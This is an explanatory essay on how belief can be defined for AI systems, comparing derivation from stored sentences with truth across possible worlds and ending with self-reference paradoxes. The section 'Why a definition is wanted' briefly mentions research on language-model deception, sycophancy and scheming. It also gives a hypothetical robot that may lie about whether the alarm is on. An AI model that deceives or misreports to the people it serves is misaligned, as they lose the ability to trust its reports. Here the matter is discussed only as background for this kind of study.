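# Defining belief for AI systems by derivation from stored sentences or by truth across possible worlds

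## What it means to ask whether a machine believes something

To believe something is to take it to be true. Philosophers use the word more broadly than everyday English does, applying it even to things nobody reflects on or doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists among ordinary beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Computer scientists have asked since at least the 1970s whether machines have beliefs. The question now comes up mostly about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

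Two formal definitions of belief could apply to a machine. On the derivability account, a system believes whatever its own rules can derive from the sentences it stores. *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) proposes this as a natural model of belief for robots. On the possible-worlds account, a system believes whatever is true in every possible world compatible with its state. This definition goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* presents the same idea as the usual reading in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief.

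### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. Hoping, doubting and believing that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life are three different attitudes towards the same proposition.

Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. Some treat a proposition as a structured object, composed of concepts roughly as a sentence is composed of words. Others treat it as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Every truth of arithmetic holds in all possible worlds, so on the second view "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" express the same proposition, and anyone who believes one believes the other.

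Asking whether a machine believes that the door is locked involves two questions. The question of content is whether some state of the machine is about the door's being locked. The question of attitude is whether that state is a belief, a wish that the door were locked, or a supposition made for the sake of argument. Chalmers (2025) shows in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that answering the content question is not enough, because an AI system might represent an earthquake or a war either because it believes that one has occurred or because it has one as a goal. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough either, since the concepts *kill* and *humans* occur in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans".

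Attitudes can also come in degrees. Credence is degree of belief, measured as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain.

One traditional way to distinguish beliefs from desires is by direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, so a person whose belief is false has made a mistake, while a person whose desire goes unfulfilled has not. Functionalists give a more detailed account, sorting mental states by their causes and effects. They hold that perception and inference typically produce beliefs, and that beliefs typically lead to assertions and combine with desires to produce action. For example, if a household robot's camera shows that the door is bolted, and this puts the robot into a state that makes it look for a key when it has to go out and answer "locked" when someone asks about the door,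 that state has the role of a belief. A state with the same content, that the door is locked, has the role of a goal if it makes the robot go and lock the door.

Neither formal definition does much to answer the attitude question. Konolige's model starts from an initial set of beliefs, and the possible-worlds account starts from a set of worlds left open. Each determines what else a system believes, given that starting point.

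### Belief as a relation between a machine's state and a sentence

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) wrote the definition of machine belief as a predicate B(s, p), which is true when a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He left open whether the object of belief should be a sentence or a proposition, though he had come to prefer propositions. He thought it impossible to write a single predicate that would work for every machine in every environment, so he proposed criteria for a good B for a given machine. The beliefs that B ascribes have to agree with our ideas of what that machine would believe, but they need not be true.

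The simplest candidate for B is the set of sentences the machine stores, but this definition seems too narrow, at least for people. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody supposes that each of these beliefs is stored separately. Philosophers call a belief explicit if the believer stores or actively holds it, and implicit if it only follows from explicit beliefs. The derivability account and the possible-worlds account are two ways to include implicit beliefs in B.

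McCarthy defended ascribing beliefs to machines on practical grounds. An engineer with a complete program listing can in principle work out everything the program will do without mentioning belief, but usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment, and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly. People who repair programs also often diagnose a fault as a false belief before looking for the code responsible. Chalmers similarly argues that a purely algorithmic explanation of present-day AI may predict its behavior better, but will not give the system's reasons, and few humans could follow it.

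A more basic objection is that machines have no minds and so have no beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe this as the default sceptical view, on which talk of a language model's beliefs is a category error. McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats. Chalmers is more careful. He writes that a thermostat may lack beliefs in the ordinary sense but plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and he proposes to study such "generalized propositional attitudes" whether or not the system has a mind. The two formal definitions can also be used without settling whether a system has a mind, because neither mentions consciousness or experience.

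### A robot with three sentences

Suppose that a house robot stores exactly three sentences:

- The door is locked. (L)
- If the door is locked, the key is in the drawer. (If L then K)
- If the key is in the drawer, the alarm is on. (If K then A)

These three sentences are the robot's base set, which it stores explicitly before it derives any others. It does not store K, "the key is in the drawer", or A, "the alarm is on", as separate sentences.

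Some current systems resemble this example. One is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with a memory of plain-English notes about its situation and plans. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that these notes function as the agent's beliefs and desires, and that English is its language of thought.

A derivation is a finite list of sentences in which every line either belongs to the base set or follows from earlier lines by one of the system's deduction rules. The most familiar rule is modus ponens: given "if P then Q" and P, write down Q. With that rule one can derive A from the robot's base set in five lines:

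1. L (base set)
2. If L then K (base set)
3. K (from 1 and 2)
4. If K then A (base set)
5. A (from 3 and 4)

The rule depends only on the form of the sentences, so a machine can apply it without any contact with doors or drawers. But each application takes time and memory. What a machine can derive also depends on which rules it has, and it may have fewer than a logic textbook.

A possible world is a way things might be in which every proposition under discussion is either true or false. The robot example has three basic propositions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds.

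| World | L: door locked | K: key in drawer | A: alarm on |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | true |
| w2 | true | true | false |
| w3 | true | false | true |
| w4 | true | false | false |
| w5 | false | true | true |
| w6 | false | true | false |
| w7 | false | false | true |
| w8 | false | false | false |

Logicians call such a table a valuation. *Notes to Epistemic Logic* (Rendsvig, Symons and Wang, 2023) describes one version, which takes a world and a basic sentence and returns "true" or "false". These values determine the truth of longer sentences at each world. "If L then K", in the sense standard in logic, is false only where L is true and K is false, so it is false at w3 and w4 and true at the other six worlds. Someone who identifies propositions with sets of worlds will say that the proposition that the door is locked is the set containing w1, w2, w3 and w4. One looks up the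 world and reads off the value, without applying a rule or following a sequence of steps.

The possible worlds relevant to belief are ways things might actually be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* distinguishes these from ways things could have gone. Someone who has just turned the key can be sure that the door is locked and still grant that it could have been left unlocked. For them, a world with an unlocked door is a way things could have been, but no longer a way they might turn out to be.

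### What a neural network stores

An engineer can read the robot's memory, but a neural network has nothing comparable to read. It consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections that each have a number, called a weight. Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 0.5 over connections with weights 1.5 and −1. It computes 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, applies a fixed function (a common one turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged), and passes 2.5 on to the next layer. The neurons' outputs are called the network's activations. They vary with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

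Training is the process that sets the weights. The developers choose a task and a measure of error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the error falls. The initial task for a language model is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The model computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the preceding ones. After "To be or not to", for instance, it might give the highest probability to "be". To turn such a model into a chatbot, developers train it further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

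This procedure never writes a sentence into the network. When the training text mentions a locked door, the algorithm shifts many weights by small amounts, and the same weights also affect predictions about unrelated subjects. A printout of the weights would contain billions of numbers but no line that reads "the door is locked". Millière and Buckner describe the representations in such networks as distributed, meaning that a pattern across many units carries the information, and they add that networks have no built-in means of handling separate meaningful symbols. A network might still have beliefs, just as a compressed photograph can show a red door without containing a line that reads "red door". But the derivability account starts from stored sentences, so anyone applying it to a network must first say what in the network would count as one.

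Training on text also makes it harder to say what a model's beliefs would be about. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, because language models learn only to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens. If so, a model that produces the words "the door is locked" has at most a belief about words. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. Such inferences ignore later rounds of training, which have other aims, and mistake a system's training objective for a full description of what the system does. Chalmers adds that very good prediction of text may require mostly true beliefs about the world, though he calls the general question "tricky". These replies don't show that any model has beliefs about doors, but they weaken the case for settling the question from the training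 objective alone, without examining the trained network.

### Lasting beliefs and current judgements

People hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. In Chalmers's example, he believes that Paris is the capital of France even while he is asleep, whereas he actively judges, at a particular time, that France has won more medals than Australia. Philosophers call the lasting belief dispositional and the active judgement occurrent. The robot has both. L stays in storage all night and becomes a current judgement when the robot retrieves it to decide whether it needs the key.

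Chalmers suggests that a neural network's lasting beliefs would sit in its weights and its current judgements in its activations. He offers this as a rough correspondence, without an experiment to support it. When a user types "my front door is locked" to a chatbot, the weights do not change, so whatever the model takes from the sentence exists only in activations computed from that conversation. On Chalmers's suggestion, the model may currently judge that the door is locked, but it has acquired no lasting belief about it. Its belief about the capital of France would be lasting, because it can name the city in one fresh conversation after another, and only the weights persist between them. Language agents fit the scheme less well, because their notes last from day to day, as the robot's sentences do, but are neither weights nor activations.

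### Why a definition is wanted

Lying is usually understood as asserting something one believes to be false, so nobody can show that a language model has lied without some view of what it believed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers refer to a model's beliefs and intentions when they define worrying behaviours such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and scheming (covertly pursuing one's own aims). It also notes that MASK, a test of lying in language models, assumes that one can elicit a model's beliefs and compare its statements with them.

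Claims that an AI system knows more than it says have the same gap. Research on eliciting latent knowledge looks for ways to make a system report what it knows but does not volunteer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, observes that deception, intention and agency all depend on belief, and that no theory of belief has won general acceptance. Without an accepted theory to use, it represents an AI system's beliefs by a causal model, a formal description of how some variables affect others. This is reasonable in a proof, but it leaves open what would make such a causal model a correct description of a particular machine.

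This simple robot shows why the definition of belief matters. Suppose its owner asks whether the alarm is on, and the robot says no. If the robot believes the alarm is on, its answer contradicts that belief, and the owner may reasonably suspect a lie. If it has no such belief, a guess or a fault in the speech program is more likely. The owner can look in the robot's memory to find out, but will see three sentences there, none of which is "the alarm is on".

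## Belief as what can be derived from stored sentences

The house robot stores three sentences: L ("the door is locked"), "If L then K" and "If K then A". Together they imply A ("the alarm is on"), but the robot doesn't store A itself. A definition on which the robot still believes A has to count more than the stored sentences as beliefs, but not everything that follows from them. The derivability account tries to do this. It grew out of a simpler idea, that to believe something is to store a sentence that means it.

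### The belief box

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner language with its own words and grammar, which need not be English or any other spoken language. On this view, someone who believes that the door is locked has an inner sentence with that meaning in their "belief box", a term Fodor took from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. Being in the box is a metaphor for guiding inference and action in the way beliefs do. If the same sentence were in a "desire box" instead, the person would want the door to be locked.

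Fodor held this view mainly because it explains how one thought can lead sensibly to another. A computer handles symbols by their form alone, but a programmer can choose rules that derive only true sentences from true sentences. Fodor thought minds work the same way. His view also explains why anyone who can believe that the dog bit the cat can believe that the cat bit the dog, since both sentences use the same words.

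A machine can literally store sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical robot whose memory contains a machine-language sentence that translates into English as "the chemical formula for water is H2O". The robot can act like a person with that belief because it is disposed to access the sentence at the right moments. In *Computational Models Of Beliefs and The Semantics Of Belief-Sentences*, Moore and Hendrix (1982) used computational models of this kind to interpret sentences about what people believe. They argued that rival interpretations, especially those based on possible worlds, have problems because they equate what makes a sentence true with what a competent speaker knows about its meaning. If the two can differ, then "Mary believes that the door is locked" might be true because of some fact about Mary's memory that ordinary English speakers don't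 know.

In the simplest version of this view, a system believes exactly the sentences it stores. Hadley (1989), in *The Many Uses of 'Belief' In Ai*, calls this the syntactic theory and reports a common complaint that it distinguishes beliefs too finely. For example, a system could believe "Mary has a brother" without believing "Mary has a male sibling". In other cases, fine distinctions are desirable. Hadley describes a child, Becky, who knows a little about Mark Twain and believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. She may well not believe that Sam Clemens wrote it, although both names refer to the same man.

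Adding derivation to storage helps with both examples. If a system has a rule for replacing "brother" with "male sibling", it believes both sentences about Mary. Becky has no stored sentence or rule that connects Twain with Clemens, so she still believes only one of the two sentences about the novel.

### Konolige's deduction model

Many AI programs of the 1980s consisted of a database of sentences and a procedure for drawing conclusions from them, usually one that missed some. Konolige's deduction model describes a believer in the same terms. It has two components, a base set B of sentences in some internal language and a set R of deduction rules. Doyle (1989), in *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, restates the definition compactly. With B as the letter for the base set, the system's beliefs are the set

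C = {p : B ⊢ᵣ p},

where B ⊢ᵣ p means that the rules in R allow a derivation of p from B.

The rules must meet three conditions. They must be sound, so that true premises never yield a false conclusion. They must be computable, so that a mechanical procedure can carry them out. Each rule must also have a bounded input, meaning that it takes a fixed number of premises, as modus ponens takes two. The last condition excludes a rule such as "if 'the window is open' is not in memory, conclude that the window is shut", because applying it requires searching everything the system believes.

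The rules need not be complete, so the robot may be unable to derive some logical consequences of B. Suppose its only rule is modus ponens, B contains "If the door is locked, the key is in the drawer", and the robot learns that the key is not in the drawer. It follows that the door is not locked, but the robot cannot derive this, because modus ponens only lets it infer the "then" part of a sentence from the "if" part.

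The system believes whatever it can derive. Konolige assumes that it applies its rules wherever they apply, so its beliefs are closed under R. If the rules are strong enough, this again gives the system far too many beliefs. *Belief and Incompleteness* illustrates the problem with two chess programs that decide not to play. Each knows the rules of chess, and those rules settle whether White can force a win, so both programs conclude that they must know whether White can. Yet no foreseeable computer could search all possible games to find out. To avoid ascribing this knowledge to the programs, one has to give them rules too weak to derive the answer.

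### Counting the steps

A system may have a good rule but stop using it when time or memory runs out. This seems to conflict with closure. If the robot stops after one use of modus ponens, it believes K ("the key is in the drawer") and "If K then A", but it has not concluded A ("the alarm is on").

Konolige's solution is to replace modus ponens with a weaker rule that limits the number of steps in a derivation. One such rule attaches a number to every sentence, with 0 for sentences in the base set. From P with the number m and "if P then Q" with the number n, the system may derive Q with the number m + n + 1, if this is no greater than a limit k. The beliefs are then closed under the weaker rule but not under ordinary modus ponens.

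| Limit k | Last step the robot can take | What it believes among L, K and A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | L |
| 1 | K, with the number 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | L and K |
| 2 | A, with the number 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | L, K and A |

If a robot answers "no" when its owner asks whether the alarm is on, the answer contradicts none of the robot's beliefs under a limit of 1. With the same stored sentences but a limit of 2, the robot believes that the alarm is on, so its answer contradicts that belief.

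Because of the limit, a system can also have contradictory beliefs without being able to derive a contradiction. Suppose someone adds "the alarm is not on" (not-A) to the robot's base set, so that its four stored sentences cannot all be true. Under a limit of 1, the robot believes L, K and not-A, but it does not believe any sentence together with its negation. Under a limit of 2, it derives A and so believes both A and not-A. Standard logic would allow it to derive any sentence from that contradiction, but the robot has no rule for doing so, so it does not come to believe everything.

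### A second store for another believer

Konolige gives a system a second store, with its own base set and rules, to represent what someone else believes. Suppose the robot has learned that its owner believes L and "If L then K". It puts both sentences in the store for the owner and applies the owner's rules to them. If it derives K, the robot concludes that the owner believes that the key is in the drawer. The robot need not believe K itself, and it can credit the owner with more or fewer rules than it has itself. The store for the owner can also contain a store for what the owner thinks the robot believes.

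Concluding that the owner does *not* believe something is harder. The robot may fail to derive A in the owner's store only because it doesn't know about a sentence the owner has. Konolige's thesis includes a theory of such ignorance, in which one limits the information available to an agent and can then show that the agent cannot derive some fact. The thesis also covers beliefs about one's own beliefs, for which the second store represents the system itself, although a language that can describe its own sentences brings problems of self-reference. Konolige also proves that his logic is sound and complete for the deduction model, and a further theorem links it to the possible-worlds models of modal logic.

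### The inference mechanism as a parameter

Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, keep the thought that a belief is something a system can work out, but they drop the separate base set and rules. Their "belief machine" has a set of possible states, an initial state S₀ and two functions. TELL takes the machine's present state and a sentence, and gives the state it enters when it receives that sentence. ASK takes a state and a sentence, and gives "yes" or "no". An agent whose machine is in state S believes a sentence φ exactly when

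ASK(S, φ) = yes.

ASK must always return an answer in finite time. Its mechanism is otherwise a parameter, chosen for each agent. Inputs and questions are sentences, but the machine may store its information as diagrams or procedures. This is very different from the belief box, because a system can believe a sentence without storing any sentences.

What the robot believes depends heavily on the mechanism, as one of the paper's example machines shows. This machine stores clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". In this form, the robot's three sentences are "L", "not L, or K" and "not K, or A". For simple sentences like these, ASK returns "yes" if all the alternatives in some stored clause also occur in the question. The robot therefore believes "the door is locked or the window is open", because the stored clause "L" is part of it. But it does not believe K, because no stored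 clause is contained in "K".

The machine can also revise its beliefs. If someone tells it that the door is not locked, it detects a contradiction with "L", which it discards, and stores the new sentence. If someone tells it instead that the key is not in the drawer, it detects no conflict, because "K" was never among its beliefs, so it adds the sentence. It now holds "L", "If L then K" and "not-K", which cannot all be true.

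Kaplan and Schubert wanted to know when one agent can find out what another believes by simulation. The robot would reason that its owner believes certain sentences, that it would believe K if it believed them, and that the owner therefore believes K. They assume that both agents have the same kind of machine, which holds exactly for identically built robots and, they suggest, roughly for people. They then prove that such reasoning never goes wrong if the machine meets three constraints:

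- *Closure*: telling the machine something it already believes does not change what it believes.
- *Finite basis*: one can bring a new machine to the same beliefs by telling it finitely many sentences, none of which makes it give up an earlier belief.
- *Commutativity*: if the machine can accept a series of sentences without giving anything up, it can do so in any order, with the same result.

The proof starts with a list of sentences that would give a new machine all of the owner's beliefs. Such a list exists by finite basis. By closure, adding the beliefs that the robot already knows about to the list changes nothing. By commutativity, the robot can move those beliefs to the front. The machine then keeps whatever it concludes from them alone when it receives the rest of the list, so those conclusions are among the owner's beliefs.

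The step-counting robot does not meet these constraints if ASK looks only at the sentence and ignores its number. Under a limit of 1, the robot believes K but not A. If its owner now tells it K, K enters the base set with the number 0 and the robot can derive A, so being told something it already believed gives it a new belief. A second robot that simulated the first, knowing only that it believed K and "If K then A", would wrongly conclude that it believed A. A limit on steps naturally describes a machine that runs out of time, but it makes what the machine believes depend on how it acquired its other beliefs.

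### Belief and discovery

Most people who can say whether 12 is prime will also say they already knew the answer, even if nobody had asked them before. To answer the same question about 97, they have to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and afterwards they say they worked it out. Kaplan and Schubert take this as a guide to the ordinary meaning of "believes". On their account, an agent believes what it can see to be true without conscious effort, given what it has learned, and discovers what it can reach only by reflection.

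On their model, the belief machine should contain only an agent's easy and automatic inferences. The agent may also reason in other ways outside it. If this reasoning establishes that 97 is prime, the agent tells the result to its belief machine, and its beliefs change. This explains how someone can learn from a proof even if they already knew all its premises.

It is harder to say where the automatic part ends. People answer some questions at once, others after a moment's hesitation and others after an hour, with no obvious point at which belief stops. An engineer may find a boundary in a robot, such as the one between a routine that runs whenever a sentence enters memory and a planner that runs on request. But that boundary may have little to do with how difficult the inferences are. A fast robot could make ten thousand inferences every time a sentence came in, and it is not clear what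 "without conscious effort" would mean for it. Konolige's limit k has a similar weakness. One can set it to match what a given machine does, but the definition gives no reason to prefer one value to another.

Doyle objects that deduction is the wrong model for many conclusions that belong among a system's beliefs. A person told that Tweety is a bird will normally assume that Tweety can fly. That conclusion does not follow logically, so a sound rule cannot derive it. In other cases a system should believe less than its stored sentences imply. It may set aside a general assumption when it learns about an exception, and if it finds that its stored sentences contradict each other, it may reason from some consistent part of them and ignore the rest.

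Doyle proposes that a system chooses which conclusions to draw by their expected usefulness. The same stored sentences can then support several different sets of beliefs, none better than the others. This definition covers more of what AI programs do than Konolige's, but we can't determine what a system believes without knowing its preferences.

A belief machine could make the inference about Tweety, because ASK may follow any procedure that terminates. But the machine would then violate commutativity. If it is told that Tweety is a penguin and then that Tweety is a bird, it has no conclusion to withdraw. In the opposite order, it first concludes that Tweety flies and then has to withdraw that conclusion. Anyone who knew only that another agent believed Tweety was a bird could no longer safely infer by simulation that the agent believed Tweety could fly.

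### What makes a store a store of beliefs

A robot can store sentences that it does not believe, such as hypotheses to test, the text of a novel, or beliefs of its owner that it rejects. Saying that the robot believes only what is in its *belief* base, or what follows from it, therefore seems to define belief in terms of belief.

Hadley thinks an appeal to action can escape this circle. A sentence belongs to an agent's belief base if the agent is willing to act as though it were true. If the sentence is too abstract to act on directly, the agent must be willing to use it as a premise in reasoning that leads to action, unless it wants to hide what it believes. The robot's sentence "the door is locked" passes this test if the robot fetches the key before going out. A sentence in the robot's copy of a novel fails because the robot doesn't act on it.

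Cautious behaviour makes the test less clear. A robot that moves quietly in case the alarm is on uses "the alarm is on" as a premise in its planning, though it may think this unlikely. Distinguishing this from belief requires looking at how the robot behaves across many situations, including those in which caution would have drawbacks. Hadley's qualification that the agent is "usually" willing to act on the sentence allows for this, but makes the test less exact than the rest of the model.

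Hadley adds that an agent can act on a sentence only if it can interpret it, at least well enough to draw consequences that matter for its experience. Builders of AI systems can usually ignore this, because the people who use a database supply the meaning of its contents. A general account of belief cannot rely on those people. Hadley acknowledges the problem but mostly sets it aside. It remains a gap in the derivability account, because rules that depend only on the form of sentences work equally well whether "L" means that the door is locked or that the moon is full.

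### Rules and the tortoise

In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too, and still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles then adds another premise linking all three to the conclusion, and the process repeats without end.

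A robot with sentences and no rules is in the tortoise's position. It stores L and "If L then K" but does nothing with them. Its owner might add "If L is true, and if L then K, then K is true", but the robot would just store this sentence too and still not derive K. At some point the robot has to act on the premises by writing down K, and storing more sentences can't replace that step. Konolige's model avoids the regress by keeping the rules in R separate from the sentences in B. A designer can also write the rules as text for an interpreter program to read, but the interpreter then needs a built-in way of operating that it does not read from anywhere.

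Information can therefore guide a system without being available to it as a sentence. Doyle takes an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, the inference from "today is Tuesday" to "tomorrow is Wednesday". A designer can store the conditional sentence "If today is Tuesday, tomorrow is Wednesday", or build in a rule that infers the second statement directly from the first. A system with the conditional sentence and enough logic can also conclude from "tomorrow is not Wednesday" that today is not Tuesday, which the rule alone does not allow. Doyle points out that such rules combine in fewer ways than statements do, and so lead to fewer beliefs.

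On the derivability account, a system that stores the conditional believes it, but a system that has only the rule does not, unless another rule lets it suppose that today is Tuesday, derive the consequence and record the result as a conditional. Yet on any Tuesday both systems will make the same plans for the next day, so someone who wants to know what a system takes for granted about the calendar would have reason to count both as believing the conditional.

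### Sentences that cannot be found

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak describes a man called Smith who knows that an open flame can ignite petrol and that the match in his hand has an open flame, yet strikes the match to see whether any petrol is left in a tank. Smith knew enough to avoid the accident but did not bring it to mind in time. In a large memory, whether human or mechanical, finding two relevant sentences can take longer than drawing a conclusion from them.

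Under Konolige's definition, a system believes every sentence it stores, however hard the sentence is to retrieve, because deriving a sentence already in the base set takes no steps. To allow for stored sentences that the system does not believe, one could restrict the base set to sentences the system can retrieve, or use a belief machine, in which the search is part of ASK. If the search stops before it finds the sentence, ASK returns "no", and the system does not have the belief.

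Whether someone can find a piece of information also depends on the question. A person who can spell "deny" without hesitation may be unable to think of a four-letter English word that ends in "eny". They will immediately say yes if asked whether "deny" is such a word. A belief machine gives the right result for each yes-or-no question taken separately. But it can't represent the difficulty of the open question, because ASK always receives a complete sentence, and the difficulty here is producing one.

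### Stalnaker's criticism of sentence storage

Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher who favours the possible-worlds account, bases a general criticism on such cases in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991). He begins with the appeal of the "sentence storage model". Storing a sentence does not automatically store its consequences, so the model seems to explain why people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

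But stored sentences alone are too few, as the example of the planets showed, and it would not be sensible to store all their consequences. Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities. From "the door is locked" one can infer "the door is locked or the moon is made of cheese", and the second half can be replaced with any other claim. Storing all these sentences would use up memory that could hold something useful. So a defender of the model has to count some unstored consequences as implicit beliefs.

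The defender cannot count every derivable sentence as a belief, because then people would again believe every consequence of what they store. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak estimated how long even a simple logical check can take. A truth table for 138 independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ rows. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would still not finish within twenty billion years. The obvious compromise is to count only the consequences that someone can easily work out.

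Stalnaker asks what the stored sentences contribute to the compromise, which counts unstored information as belief if it is easy to access. A person can immediately produce "there are fewer than a hundred planets" without having stored it, while a stored sentence may be hard to access, as Smith's was. If easy access makes unstored information a belief, it is arbitrary to count a hard-to-access sentence as a belief merely because it is stored. The important distinction is between accessible and inaccessible information, and both stored and derived information can fall on either side of it.

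The same information may also be accessible for one purpose and not for another, as the example of "deny" shows, so a list of accessible sentences cannot simply replace the list of stored ones. Stalnaker thinks of belief in terms of the information an agent has available to guide its actions. Sentences in the head may explain how a particular agent uses information this way, but they do not define what it believes.

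Cherniak's own view gives the defender some support. He holds that an agent must make some of the inferences that are appropriate given its beliefs and desires, but need not make all of them, and that something that made none would have no beliefs. This explains why derivation belongs in a definition of belief and not just in a theory of intelligence. It also shows that Konolige's definition is too permissive by itself. The definition allows R to be empty, so a machine that only stored sentences, as a filing cabinet does, would count as believing its base set.

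A defender can also argue that knowing the mechanism helps predict behavior. Two robots may give the same answers today, but if one has a limit of 1 and the other a limit of 2, an engineer who knows this can predict which will fail on a new problem. A description of the information available to each robot does not explain the difference. This is a good reason to study the mechanism, but it does not answer Stalnaker's point about the definition of belief. Kaplan and Schubert's version withstands his criticism better than the belief box does because it never required storage. It defines belief by which questions a system can readily answer, which is already close to what Stalnaker recommends.

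### The queen that comes out early

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who thought that what a system believes depends on patterns in its behaviour, described a harder case in a review of Fodor's book. The designer of one chess program had criticised a rival program to him, saying that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent who knew this could expect to spend the game chasing the queen around the board. Yet Dennett reported that nothing stored in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".

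Derivation does not help here as it did with the planets. A chess program of this kind searches through possible moves and scores each resulting position. Suppose the score rises with the number of squares its pieces can reach. A queen in the middle of the board reaches many squares, so moves that bring her out early tend to score highest. The program's rules produce scores and moves, and applying them never produces a general statement about queens. A programmer could work one out by studying the code, but under this definition only what the program itself can derive counts.

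Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a computer has to represent its data explicitly, but not its program. The chess program represents the positions it examines, and those representations cause its moves. Its tendency to bring out the queen is part of how it operates, as modus ponens is in the robot, and Fodor does not count it as one of the program's thoughts. This keeps the definition consistent and fits what Carroll's tortoise shows about rules. But it means the designer was not literally reporting a belief when he said what the rival program "thinks", even though an opponent could learn more about how the program would play from his remark than from a list of the positions in its memory.

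## Paradoxes that arise when belief is a property of sentences

Konolige lets a robot use a second store to represent its own beliefs. To reason about those beliefs in general, the robot needs a language that can describe sentences as well as objects such as doors and keys. Logicians have known since the 1960s that such a language leads to contradictions when combined with some natural assumptions about knowledge or belief. This seems to be a problem for the derivability account in particular, because it makes belief a property of sentences.

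### Predicates and operators

A formal language can express "the robot believes that the door is locked" in two ways. The first treats "believes" as a predicate, which applies to names of things, as "is red" does. A sentence's quotation can serve as its name, so the formula is Bel('L'), where L stands for "the door is locked". The second treats "the robot believes that" as an operator, which attaches directly to a sentence to make a longer one, as "not" does. Modal logic, the logic of words like "necessarily" and "possibly", uses operators and writes Bel L, without quotation marks.

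Predicates can express more than the usual operators because they combine with "every" and "some". Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments*, gives the example of one agent who believes that it knows everything a second agent knows. The operators can express this only for one sentence at a time. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, argues that a machine with common sense needs to be able to generalize in this way, because otherwise it could not represent the thought that one of its beliefs is false. He also thinks it must be able to describe substitutions, for instance to explain why it said "Mr. Smith is here" and not "John is here".

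But a language that can name its sentences and describe substitutions can also express sentences about themselves. Consider this incomplete sentence:

*The robot does not believe what you get when you fill the blank in ___ with its own quotation.*

Filling the template's blank with the template's own quotation produces a sentence, D, about the result of that same substitution. D is therefore about itself, and it is true if and only if the robot does not believe D. Kurt Gödel showed how to do the same in arithmetic, using numbers as names for sentences. So a machine that can reason about whole numbers can form D as soon as its language has a predicate for its own beliefs.

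### The theorems of Montague and Thomason

Bolander lists six principles that seem natural for an ideal reasoner. In them, p and q can be any sentences of the language, including D, and the arrow means "if … then".

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Bel('p') → p | What the robot believes is true. |
| Self-trust | Bel('Bel('p') → p') | The robot believes that if it believes p, then p. |
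| Closure | Bel('p → q') → (Bel('p') → Bel('q')) | The robot's beliefs are closed under modus ponens. |
| Theorems | Bel('p'), if formal arithmetic proves p | The robot believes all theorems of arithmetic. |
| Introspection | Bel('p') → Bel('Bel('p')') | If the robot believes p, it believes that it does. |
| Consistency | not Bel('p and not p') | The robot believes no contradiction. |

In 1963, Richard Montague proved that formal arithmetic is inconsistent with Truth, Self-trust, Closure and Theorems taken together. These four principles are plausible for knowledge, with "knows" in place of "believes". Since beliefs can be false, Truth is not plausible for belief. Richmond Thomason proved in 1980 that formal arithmetic is also inconsistent with the other five principles, which don't include Truth. One can derive a contradiction from them as follows:

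1. Arithmetic proves that D is true if and only if the robot does not believe D. By Theorems, the robot believes this.
2. By Self-trust, the robot believes that if it believes D, then D.
3. By Closure, the robot can combine these beliefs. If it believed D, then D would be true, and so it would not believe D. The robot concludes that it does not believe D.
4. By the first step, this conclusion is equivalent to D, so the robot believes D.
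5. By Introspection, the robot believes that it believes D. But it also believes that it does not, so it believes a contradiction, which Consistency rules out.

Giving up Self-trust is enough to avoid the contradiction, because the other four principles are all true if "believes" means "can prove in Peano arithmetic", the standard theory of the whole numbers, provided that theory is consistent. Self-trust is also a stronger assumption than it looks. A robot that accepts it for every sentence regards itself as infallible, whereas most people would say that some of their beliefs are probably false.

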